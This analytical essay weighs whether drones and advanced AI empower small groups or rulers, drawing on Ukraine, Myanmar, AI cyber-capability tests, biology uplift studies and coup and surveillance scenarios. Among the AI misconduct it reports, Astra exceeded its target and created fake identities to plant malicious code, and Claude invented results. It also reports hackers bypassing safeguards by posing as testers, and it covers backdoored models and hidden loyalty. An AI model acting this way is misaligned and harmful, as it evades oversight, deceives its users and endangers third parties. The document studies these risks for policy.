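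Small drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine far more than the 2022 paper would suggest. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, and found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Soldiers and vehicles now risk attack many kilometres behind the front, which makes it very hard to mass troops for a breakthrough. Russia, which was on the offensive, took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. This looks like a large change in how armies fight, mostly to the defenders' benefit.

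Neither country has gained a lasting advantage from it. CNAS (2024), another Washington research organisation, explained that this is because the parts are commercial, so each side quickly copies the other's inventions. The same copying took place in Myanmar, and in the basic contest formula a tool that both sides adopt does not change the odds. The sceptics were therefore right about who wins, but they underestimated how much the fighting would change. *The drone revolution?*, an article in a Cambridge journal, criticises the division of scholars into believers and sceptics, and argues that they have drawn too many lessons from American interventions.

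Ukraine also shows that cheap weapons become expensive in large numbers. It made well over a million small drones in 2024. At $500 each, a million would cost $500 million, nearly three times what al-Shabaab, one of the richer armed groups, was estimated to collect in a year. A single drone fits Orwell's idea of a democratic weapon, but a war that uses thousands a day needs factories, and most of the world's small drones and their parts come from China. Zachary Abuza, a professor at the US National War College, told DW that China's restrictions had slowed the resistance's purchases but not stopped them, since buyers can order separate parts or look elsewhere.

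### Who can afford the answer

Orwell's rule also holds only until somebody finds a way to counter the weapon. Jamming partly counters drones, and in Myanmar the army was not the only force that could afford it. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, the strongest of the ethnic armies, used electronic warfare to bring down junta drones supplying soldiers trapped in an air defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. ACLED reported that the well-funded Kachin army could also get round the army's jammers. A small group in Sagaing, by contrast, went back to fighting on foot after it lost seven drones to jamming.

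Russia and Ukraine have adopted drones that jammers cannot stop, but Arnold notes that Myanmar's resistance had not done so by 2025. Each round of competition between drones and defences costs more and requires better suppliers, so the advantage shifts from a few students with a 3D printer to organisations with money, whether or not they are states.

Jammers mostly protect armies. Myanmar's army put them around its bases and supply routes, but nobody put any around the villages. ACLED could confirm that the army's drones had killed 191 people by May 2025, at least 158 of them civilians. The army also began dropping bombs from paramotors (motorised paragliders) over places where people lacked the rifle ammunition to shoot at them. Villagers in Michoacán are similarly exposed to the cartels. A government can therefore defend its soldiers well against drones and still break Hobbes's bargain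 by failing to protect the people who are supposed to obey it.

Armed groups can also use drones to harass a government in places they have no hope of ruling. In September 2026 Myanmar's resistance, which held no ground nearby, sent six drones to attack the airport at Mandalay, the country's second city. The airport, which shares its site with an air force base, closed for two days. The resistance said it had killed five military personnel, but AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base* reported no immediate evidence of damage. The attack took 12 resistance units, and the army's jets kept flying elsewhere. An attack on another air base in November 2024 damaged two aircraft, but it took nearly a year to plan and the attackers lost a dozen drones.

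Taking and holding a town requires much more than drones. ACLED reports that earlier drone attacks allowed fighters to capture the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties, but somebody then had to garrison it. At Falam, in the western hills, the army kept jammers running at its last base while jets bombed the besiegers, and the resistance captured the base with rifles in 2025. By May 2026 the army had retaken the town, which Myanmar Peace Monitor attributes to the defenders' shortage of men and ammunition. The army has also had difficulty holding territory, on a larger scale. Arnold found that the army's drones were most useful in concentrated battles around towns, and that the resistance fighters it drove out regrouped in the countryside and resumed ambushing convoys.

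## How much destructive power could advanced AI give individuals and small groups?

Myanmar's resistance could buy drones, but it also needed people to hold a town and engineers to get round jamming. Small groups are usually short of expertise and labour, and advanced AI could provide some of both. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can explain a technique to someone who never studied it. An AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can complete long tasks by itself, can also do the work. Taylor's estimate that he could now run alone an operation that took Russia about 500 people is mostly a claim about labour.

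Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. A skilled hacker who works twice as fast with AI has gained uplift, but he was already a threat. The argument about mass empowerment holds only if AI gives the ability to do serious harm to large numbers of people who lacked it.

### Counting the attackers

The number of successful attacks to expect in a year is roughly:

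people able to attack × share of them willing in a given year × chance of success

Suppose that each year, one in a million people with the skill to carry out a highly destructive attack attempts one. If 10,000 people have the skill, we should expect 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. If a tool gives the skill to 100 million people, we should expect 100 attempts a year, or about two a week, even though people are no more malicious than before.

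The chance of success and the severity of each attack can matter just as much. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 specialists | 0.01 | 50% | 0.005 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 100 million people, crude attacks | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 million people, attacks as deadly as a specialist's | 100 | 1% | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
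| The same, but one in ten million willing | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The government fails to protect someone from crude attacks every year, but the expected deaths from these attacks are one-fiftieth of those from a few specialists who succeed once in two centuries. Wittes feared a third case, in which many people can do what specialists do.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an assumption, but gun attacks offer a rough check. Most of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States can get a gun. The FBI counted 61 "active shooter" attacks there in 2021, about one per four million adults, and 24 in 2024, about one per eleven million. Most of these attackers killed few people, and the share of people who want to kill thousands is presumably smaller still. The share willing to steal money or data is much larger, so a tool that helps thieves should produce many more attacks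 than a tool that helps mass murderers.

The formula also treats ability and willingness as unrelated, though they probably aren't. Someone who spends ten years becoming a microbiologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice warning signs. A tool that replaces the training also removes these restraints, so the people it enables could be more dangerous on average than today's specialists. If the FBI was right about its suspect, a specialist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, but one case is too few to estimate how often specialists carry out attacks.

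### Machines that can hack

The best public evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, on expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a small system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

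A real intrusion requires many steps in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But nobody was defending the network, and the models began with access to it.

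According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models getting better in general at programming and working independently. If so, a company cannot prevent its models from gaining this ability just by not teaching them to hack.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate for the strongest models is imprecise because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

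AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It had strong protections and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken it in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

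GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave the models a goal and no further guidance. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in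 AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the NCSC also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), since a larger budget or a human helper could improve on them.

OpenAI reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra before AISI published. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's own scale for cyber risk. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, found that Astra solved 63% of the easier tasks in a test against current commercial software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6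 Sol.

None of these tests measured how much the models would help a human attacker, which the formula requires. If a model needs only a goal from its user, the number of people able to attack would depend mainly on how many can get it without its safeguards. An agent might even attack when no person is willing to. In separate AISI tests described by Notebookcheck, Astra went beyond its assigned target in a simulated exercise and created fake identities to get malicious code into an unrelated software project.

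### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running tests. Claude also invented some results, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its output. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could verify. If its account is right, AI replaced much of the human labour in the campaign, but the state behind it already had plenty of people to do such work.

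A tool called ARTEX put similar methods within reach of people without state backing. A Chinese engineer published it free in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. It runs agents that find and exploit weaknesses, using whatever AI model the user connects. The FBI warned on 13 November that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise could run complex attacks on many targets at once. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, adds that both criminals and states were using it.

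The clearest small-group case comes from South Korea. Police there arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with the AI hacking tool ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Seven people could also have stolen a great deal without AI, and no one has estimated how much ARTEX added.

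Two other campaigns give a rough idea of how often attacks succeed. A group that Microsoft considers aligned with China tried to enter more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft accounts after compromising a backup service they used. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this figure counts sign-in attempts, though some reports treated it as the number of breaches. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, or about 7%. A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or under 5%. The true rates may be higher, since victims often don't know they have been breached. At 5%, a group able to make only one attempt a month would succeed about once in 20 months, whereas a group that automates a hundred attempts a month would succeed about five times a month.

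These attacks resemble the crude ones in the table more than the deadly ones, because they mostly stole data and interrupted services. In late 2026 an AI-assisted attack disrupted some of the British welfare department's online services for days. Hacking can kill, and a London hospital trust linked a patient's death to delays caused by a 2024 attack on a blood-testing company, but such deaths are rare and seldom intended.

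People can also easily blame AI for failures without evidence that it caused them. Some people suspected a connection when Microsoft services, American air traffic control and several large banks suffered failures within days of the FBI's warning. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX and had traced several to technical faults.

### Biology and hands-on skill

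The most severe attacks people worry about are biological. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that making a biological weapon depends less on information than on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside someone who already has it. Soviet scientists needed years to reproduce a proven anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan, even with written instructions and experienced colleagues. In her account, management mattered as much as skill, because a programme fails if its specialists don't work well together.

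Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that used nerve gas in Tokyo, is the usual example of a private group that tried and failed to make biological weapons. It had money, laboratories and scientists, and it tried for years before turning to gas. In 1993 it released what it hoped was deadly anthrax over part of Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody caught the disease.

An AI model can answer questions at any hour, so it might replace some of what a novice would learn from a colleague. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in an equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They all received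 safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and half to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But the researchers had planned for about 40% with AI and 19% without, and because so few people finished, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

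An uplift of 1.4 is small beside the ten-thousandfold increase in capable people in the worked example. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, because participants received a working laboratory and supplies and never had to combine the stages into one project. It therefore gives fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable novices to make weapons. It is weaker evidence about 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case.

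The study's details also complicate the argument about tacit skill. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practice, yet 55% of participants without AI and 69% of those with it succeeded. On a later task, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models might correct these gaps in knowledge sooner than they can teach anyone to handle equipment. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique.

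Tests that measure only planning, and not the laboratory work needed to carry out a plan, find that AI helps people more. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training acquire such a weapon.

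OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra less dangerous in biology than in hacking. It rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical", according to Notebookcheck. High means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known threat, while Critical means that it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or do all the work without people. These ratings are precautionary judgements by the companies that sell the models, and are based mostly on questions and simulated tasks because laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

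Franz (2025), in *Securing the Biotechnology Frontier*, argues that governments cannot rely on the old barriers as AI gets better at biological design. She cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery program so that it sought toxic compounds. Within hours it had proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. But an attacker would still have to make the substance and deliver it, and Aum had trouble with both.

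Kempkey and colleagues describe how AI could help terrorists before any laboratory work begins. A terrorist who works alone has nobody to consult when a plan goes wrong, while one who takes instructions from a group risks having the police intercept the messages. AI could give a lone attacker flexible advice without that risk. The researchers judge that AI planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success, but that practical obstacles limit how severe the attacks can be. They estimate only the direction of these changes, not their size.

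### How fast the capability spreads

A dangerous ability matters less to this argument if only three companies have it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months.

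If that gap persists, then between January and April 2027 open-weight models would match what GPT-6 Astra could do at its release in September 2026. That estimate may be too early, because open-weight models often do better on standard tests than in practice, and the gap could widen if the mostly Chinese companies that publish the strongest ones stop doing so. Even a model that matched Astra on average might not match it on a task as hard as Zero Energy.

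The spread of ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, suggests that many attackers don't need the best model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that most users relied on cheap Chinese models, especially from DeepSeek, which did not refuse requests presented as security testing. ARTEX is most effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old software. Its author removed the original code in October, but copies and a paid version remained available.

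The cost of computing somewhat slows the spread of these capabilities. The largest open-weight models need servers with several specialised chips, which cost more than $250,000 to buy in 2025, although companies rented them out for around $20 an hour. Epoch estimated that year that a model able to run on a single high-end consumer graphics card could match the best models of about a year earlier. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, $100,000 would pay for about 600 attacks on a network like Zero Energy. A criminal gang could afford that, but a government or large company can buy far more computing, and a few owners control much of the world's supply.

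For closed models, the main obstacle to misuse is the developer's control over access. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs programs that look for abuse, and investigates suspicious accounts. It also limits who can use Astra's full hacking abilities. These controls make misuse harder but do not end it, as the hackers who deceived Claude showed. Amazon found ARTEX agents searching for other people's passwords to commercial AI services, and attackers using the stolen accounts to pay for further searches.

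### Whether defenders gain first

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. OpenAI says that Astra found two previously unknown ways to escape a protective barrier in Google's Chrome browser during testing, and that the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers. AISI writes that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this search and find that defenders eventually gain the advantage, provided that users repair each flaw as soon as a defender finds it.

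In December 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to deal with security weaknesses within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they could not maintain them. Many organisations would struggle to do either. Restricting access to the best models may give large software companies a few months' lead over attackers, but it does much less for a small supplier that has no security staff and will not install a security fix for a year.

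Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders benefit first overall. AISI left human defenders out of its simulations, and counts of real breaches omit attacks that failed because a defender had already fixed the flaw. The evidence from 2026 is clearer on which defenders are losing. The FBI noted that ARTEX's traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms, so a well-staffed organisation has some chance of noticing it. But attackers sometimes need less than three hours, so an organisation that reads its alerts the next morning has almost no chance of noticing in time.

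In biology, defenders could be slower still. Companies designed the first Covid vaccines within days or weeks of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but needed about eleven months to test one and get it approved, and far longer to vaccinate most of the world. The laboratory and factory work that holds back attackers therefore holds back defenders too. Even if robots or better instruction made that work easy for both, an attacker would need to succeed only once, while a government would still have to vaccinate millions of people.

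## How could advanced AI strengthen rulers instead?

The AI agents that broke into AISI's hardest test network could work as well for a secret police force as for a criminal gang, and a government can usually afford to run more of them. But AI could probably help a ruler more by replacing people than by providing better weapons. Every ruler so far has needed large numbers of people to fight, keep records and pay taxes, and AI might make those people unnecessary.

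### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Citizens kept the vote when mass armies shrank, partly because governments still needed their taxes and labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if governments stop needing those too.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state cannot function without them. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to run schools, and one that depends on conscripts has a reason not to anger their families. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because no state has ever been without it.

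Tax shows how the influence could shrink. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%, and wages make up 60% of income, roughly their share in the United States. Out of every 100 units of income, it collects 30, of which 18 come from wages. If AI doubled total income but wages fell to 10% of it, the government would collect 60 units, only 6 of them from wages. Even if every wage earner stopped paying, it would still have 54, nearly twice the 30 it collected before. In the contest formula, the state's effort would no longer depend much on whether its people supported it.

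A government that harms too many people risks losing its police and army, because their members have families and neighbours. Individual soldiers can refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would remove both restraints on a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft and interpret more of the law, and they worry that the law could become too complicated for anyone to follow or challenge without AI's help.

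This could happen without anyone plotting it. A government that keeps human officials may be slower and poorer than a rival that replaces them with AI, so each step makes sense on its own. Many of the results would be welcome, such as less crime, less petty corruption and quicker public services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

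Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI and sharing them out, would leave people who live on the payments far more dependent on the government than it is on them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

### How far the comparison with oil states goes

No country has yet replaced its workforce with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues turn to "rentier states", a term that Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed in a 1987 book. A rentier state lives largely on income from outside its own economy, usually oil revenue. It has little need to tax its people, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends its money. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and leading families.

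Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with high taxes. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the comparison supports the fear about AI only where the state collects the money, rather than a company beyond its reach.

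Even rich oil states have also depended on their workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, but oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and helped bring him down. An economy run by AI might have few workers who could do the same, so in this respect its rulers could be more independent than any oil monarch. But many oil states had weak parliaments or none when the money arrived. Citizens of an established democracy would still have courts, parties and votes while AI was taking over the economy, and could use them to protect their position if they acted early enough.

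### Seizing power with few helpers

Gradual change could leave the same officials in office, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one, might use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Coup plotters have always had to persuade some soldiers to join and others to stay out of the way, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely do either. The paper describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people a plotter has to persuade.

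AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state is often also the formal commander of the armed forces, and could reasonably ask for military robots that obey his orders. If designers programmed the robots to follow both the law and the commander without specifying which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A crisis would make this more likely, because a government would have less time for testing and debate.

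Another danger is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the public but secretly works for somebody else. The head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI and tell it to build this loyalty into every later model, including, eventually, one that controlled weapons. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic created a crude version of such hidden behaviour by training a model to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023, but to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted it deliberately, and hiding one such behaviour is much easier than hiding a lasting plan from a military's auditors.

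Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. They could break into an army's autonomous weapons or build a force of their own in secret. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

Such a group might also find it easier to hold on to power than Levine and Modica's "zealots", who had no officials or courts to run a state. Plotters with a large and obedient AI workforce might be able to run a country from the start, and could later dispense with the people who had helped them. This is one way a technology that greatly empowers a few individuals could produce a more centralised state than any before it.

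Forethought says the risk depends on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, including systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers. By December 2026, AI had come closest to that level in hacking, at least in tests where nobody was defending the network, but no army was close to doing without soldiers.

### Watching everyone

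In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, but it could not watch everyone at once. In the blog post *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, onepercentrule expects AI to remove that limit.

If each East German had spoken for two hours a day, listening to everything would have taken 32 million hours a day, the full working day of four million people, or a quarter of the population. In 2023 OpenAI charged 36 cents an hour for automatic transcription. At that price, transcribing it all would cost about $11.5 million a day, or $4.2 billion a year. That is expensive, but a medium-sized state could afford it, though the figure leaves out the cost of collecting the recordings and analysing the transcripts.

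Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe how cheap monitoring could let governments punish every minor offence, including those that officers have always overlooked. Police now usually look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could examine all of it continuously. In their example, Tesla recalled driving software in 2022 that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Officers rarely punish people for this, but the software had made every instance visible to the regulator.

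The political scientist James Scott wrote that governments try to make society "legible", meaning easy to record and measure. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", because people could use AI to create false identities and complicated financial arrangements that officials cannot follow. Electronic payments have helped to suppress black markets in India, for example, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than any government could understand.

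Mistakes are another limit. Suppose 1,600 of the 16 million people are planning violence, and the software correctly flags 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The police then have a list of about 160,000 innocent people and fewer than 1,600 dangerous ones. A government bound by courts has to investigate them all before it can act, while a dictator can stop everyone on the list from travelling or working. Error-prone surveillance therefore helps a ruler suppress a population more than it helps a lawful government find an attacker.

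Forecasts that AI could strengthen rulers extrapolate from digital repression that researchers have already measured in China and Syria, but Bullock and colleagues support their claims about perfect enforcement with arguments rather than measurements.

### Chips and money

Both halves of Orwell's rule about expensive and cheap weapons apply to AI. Developing the best model is expensive, like building a battleship, but once somebody publishes it, others can copy it for almost nothing.

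Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and that data centres could eventually cost hundreds of billions. Few organisations can spend that much, and serving each extra customer costs little, so the industry has some features of a natural monopoly. Forethought noted in 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on a difficult test of scientific knowledge. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Since October 2022, the United States has used its influence over this supply to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

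More computing power lets an actor run more AI workers at once. If a state spends $1 billion on hacking agents and a gang spends $100,000, the state can apply 10,000 times as much effort. The gang's share in the contest formula is then about 0.01% at m = 1 and about 1% at m = 0.5. The gang can still do damage wherever one successful attack is enough, but it has almost no prospect of replacing the state.

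The gap could widen if AI does most of the research that improves AI, because the leading project would then progress faster than its rivals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include extreme concentration of power among the challenges this could bring. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break. He calls this a "tail risk", meaning he considers it unlikely but serious.

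### Whether power moves to companies

The firms that own the best models might gain more from AI than either states or citizens. In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most powerful hacking models. Anthropic offered Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Daybreak. Banks, software companies and government agencies needed these private firms' permission to use the models.

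That changed during the summer. In June, Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported growing criticism of White House efforts to limit the newest models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use them, according to ChinaTechNews's repost, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The report also says that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, interpreted this as a shift of power from technology giants to the government. The government was not exercising that power very clearly, judging by The Information's *Confusion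 Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, about the "trusted partner" programme that lets chosen companies use new models before the public.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is better documented because it reached the courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security risk under two laws. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

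On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, ruling it unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that because Anthropic had trained its restrictions into the model, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

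Anthropic's refusal resembles a soldier's refusal to carry out an order, except that one company's decision covers every copy of its model. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing this kind of restraint on rulers. But it also lets a few unelected executives decide what an army may do. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Both sides have a reasonable complaint, but the Pentagon was in a stronger position because it could buy from Anthropic's competitors.

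The government has more legal power over these companies than expertise about their products. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to the White House, and critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings.

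Much of the checking therefore falls to the companies. In December 2026 six firms that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies choose their own auditors, so this is a weak form of state control.

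Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that no government, democratic or authoritarian, can now hold AI to account. He reasons that companies can move between jurisdictions while regulators cannot, and that governments that buy surveillance tools from these companies are reluctant to reveal how the tools work. He quotes an executive of the data company Palantir, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". He also claims that autonomous AI escapes the law altogether, because it is not a legal person and cannot fear punishment. This goes too far, since a court can still punish whoever owns or runs the system, just as it can punish the owner of a dangerous dog. The events of 2026 also suggest that a determined government can coerce an AI company quite severely. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that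 existing American law would let the government take control of advanced AI as a military technology.

States have absorbed powerful companies before. Britain's East India Company once had a larger army than Britain itself and ruled much of India, until Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown in 1858. But the company had governed for about a century by then. Countries without their own AI industry also have much less control over American or Chinese AI companies than the US and Chinese governments do.

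### Despotism and weakness at once

Bullock and colleagues apply Acemoglu and Robinson's "narrow corridor", the space between a despotic state and an absent one, to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches at least the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Cheap surveillance and automated officials could push a free society towards despotism. If private groups gain the same abilities faster than governments can adapt, the society could instead move towards a state that cannot enforce its laws.

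Bullock and colleagues argue that free institutions do not sustain themselves, and that earlier technologies also disturbed the balance. Factories brought workers together in large numbers, which made mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues connect the internet with the Arab uprisings of 2011 and the rise of populism, and expect AGI to be a larger shock of the same kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* makes a plainer version of the argument, comparing democracy to walking a tightrope in gusts of wind.

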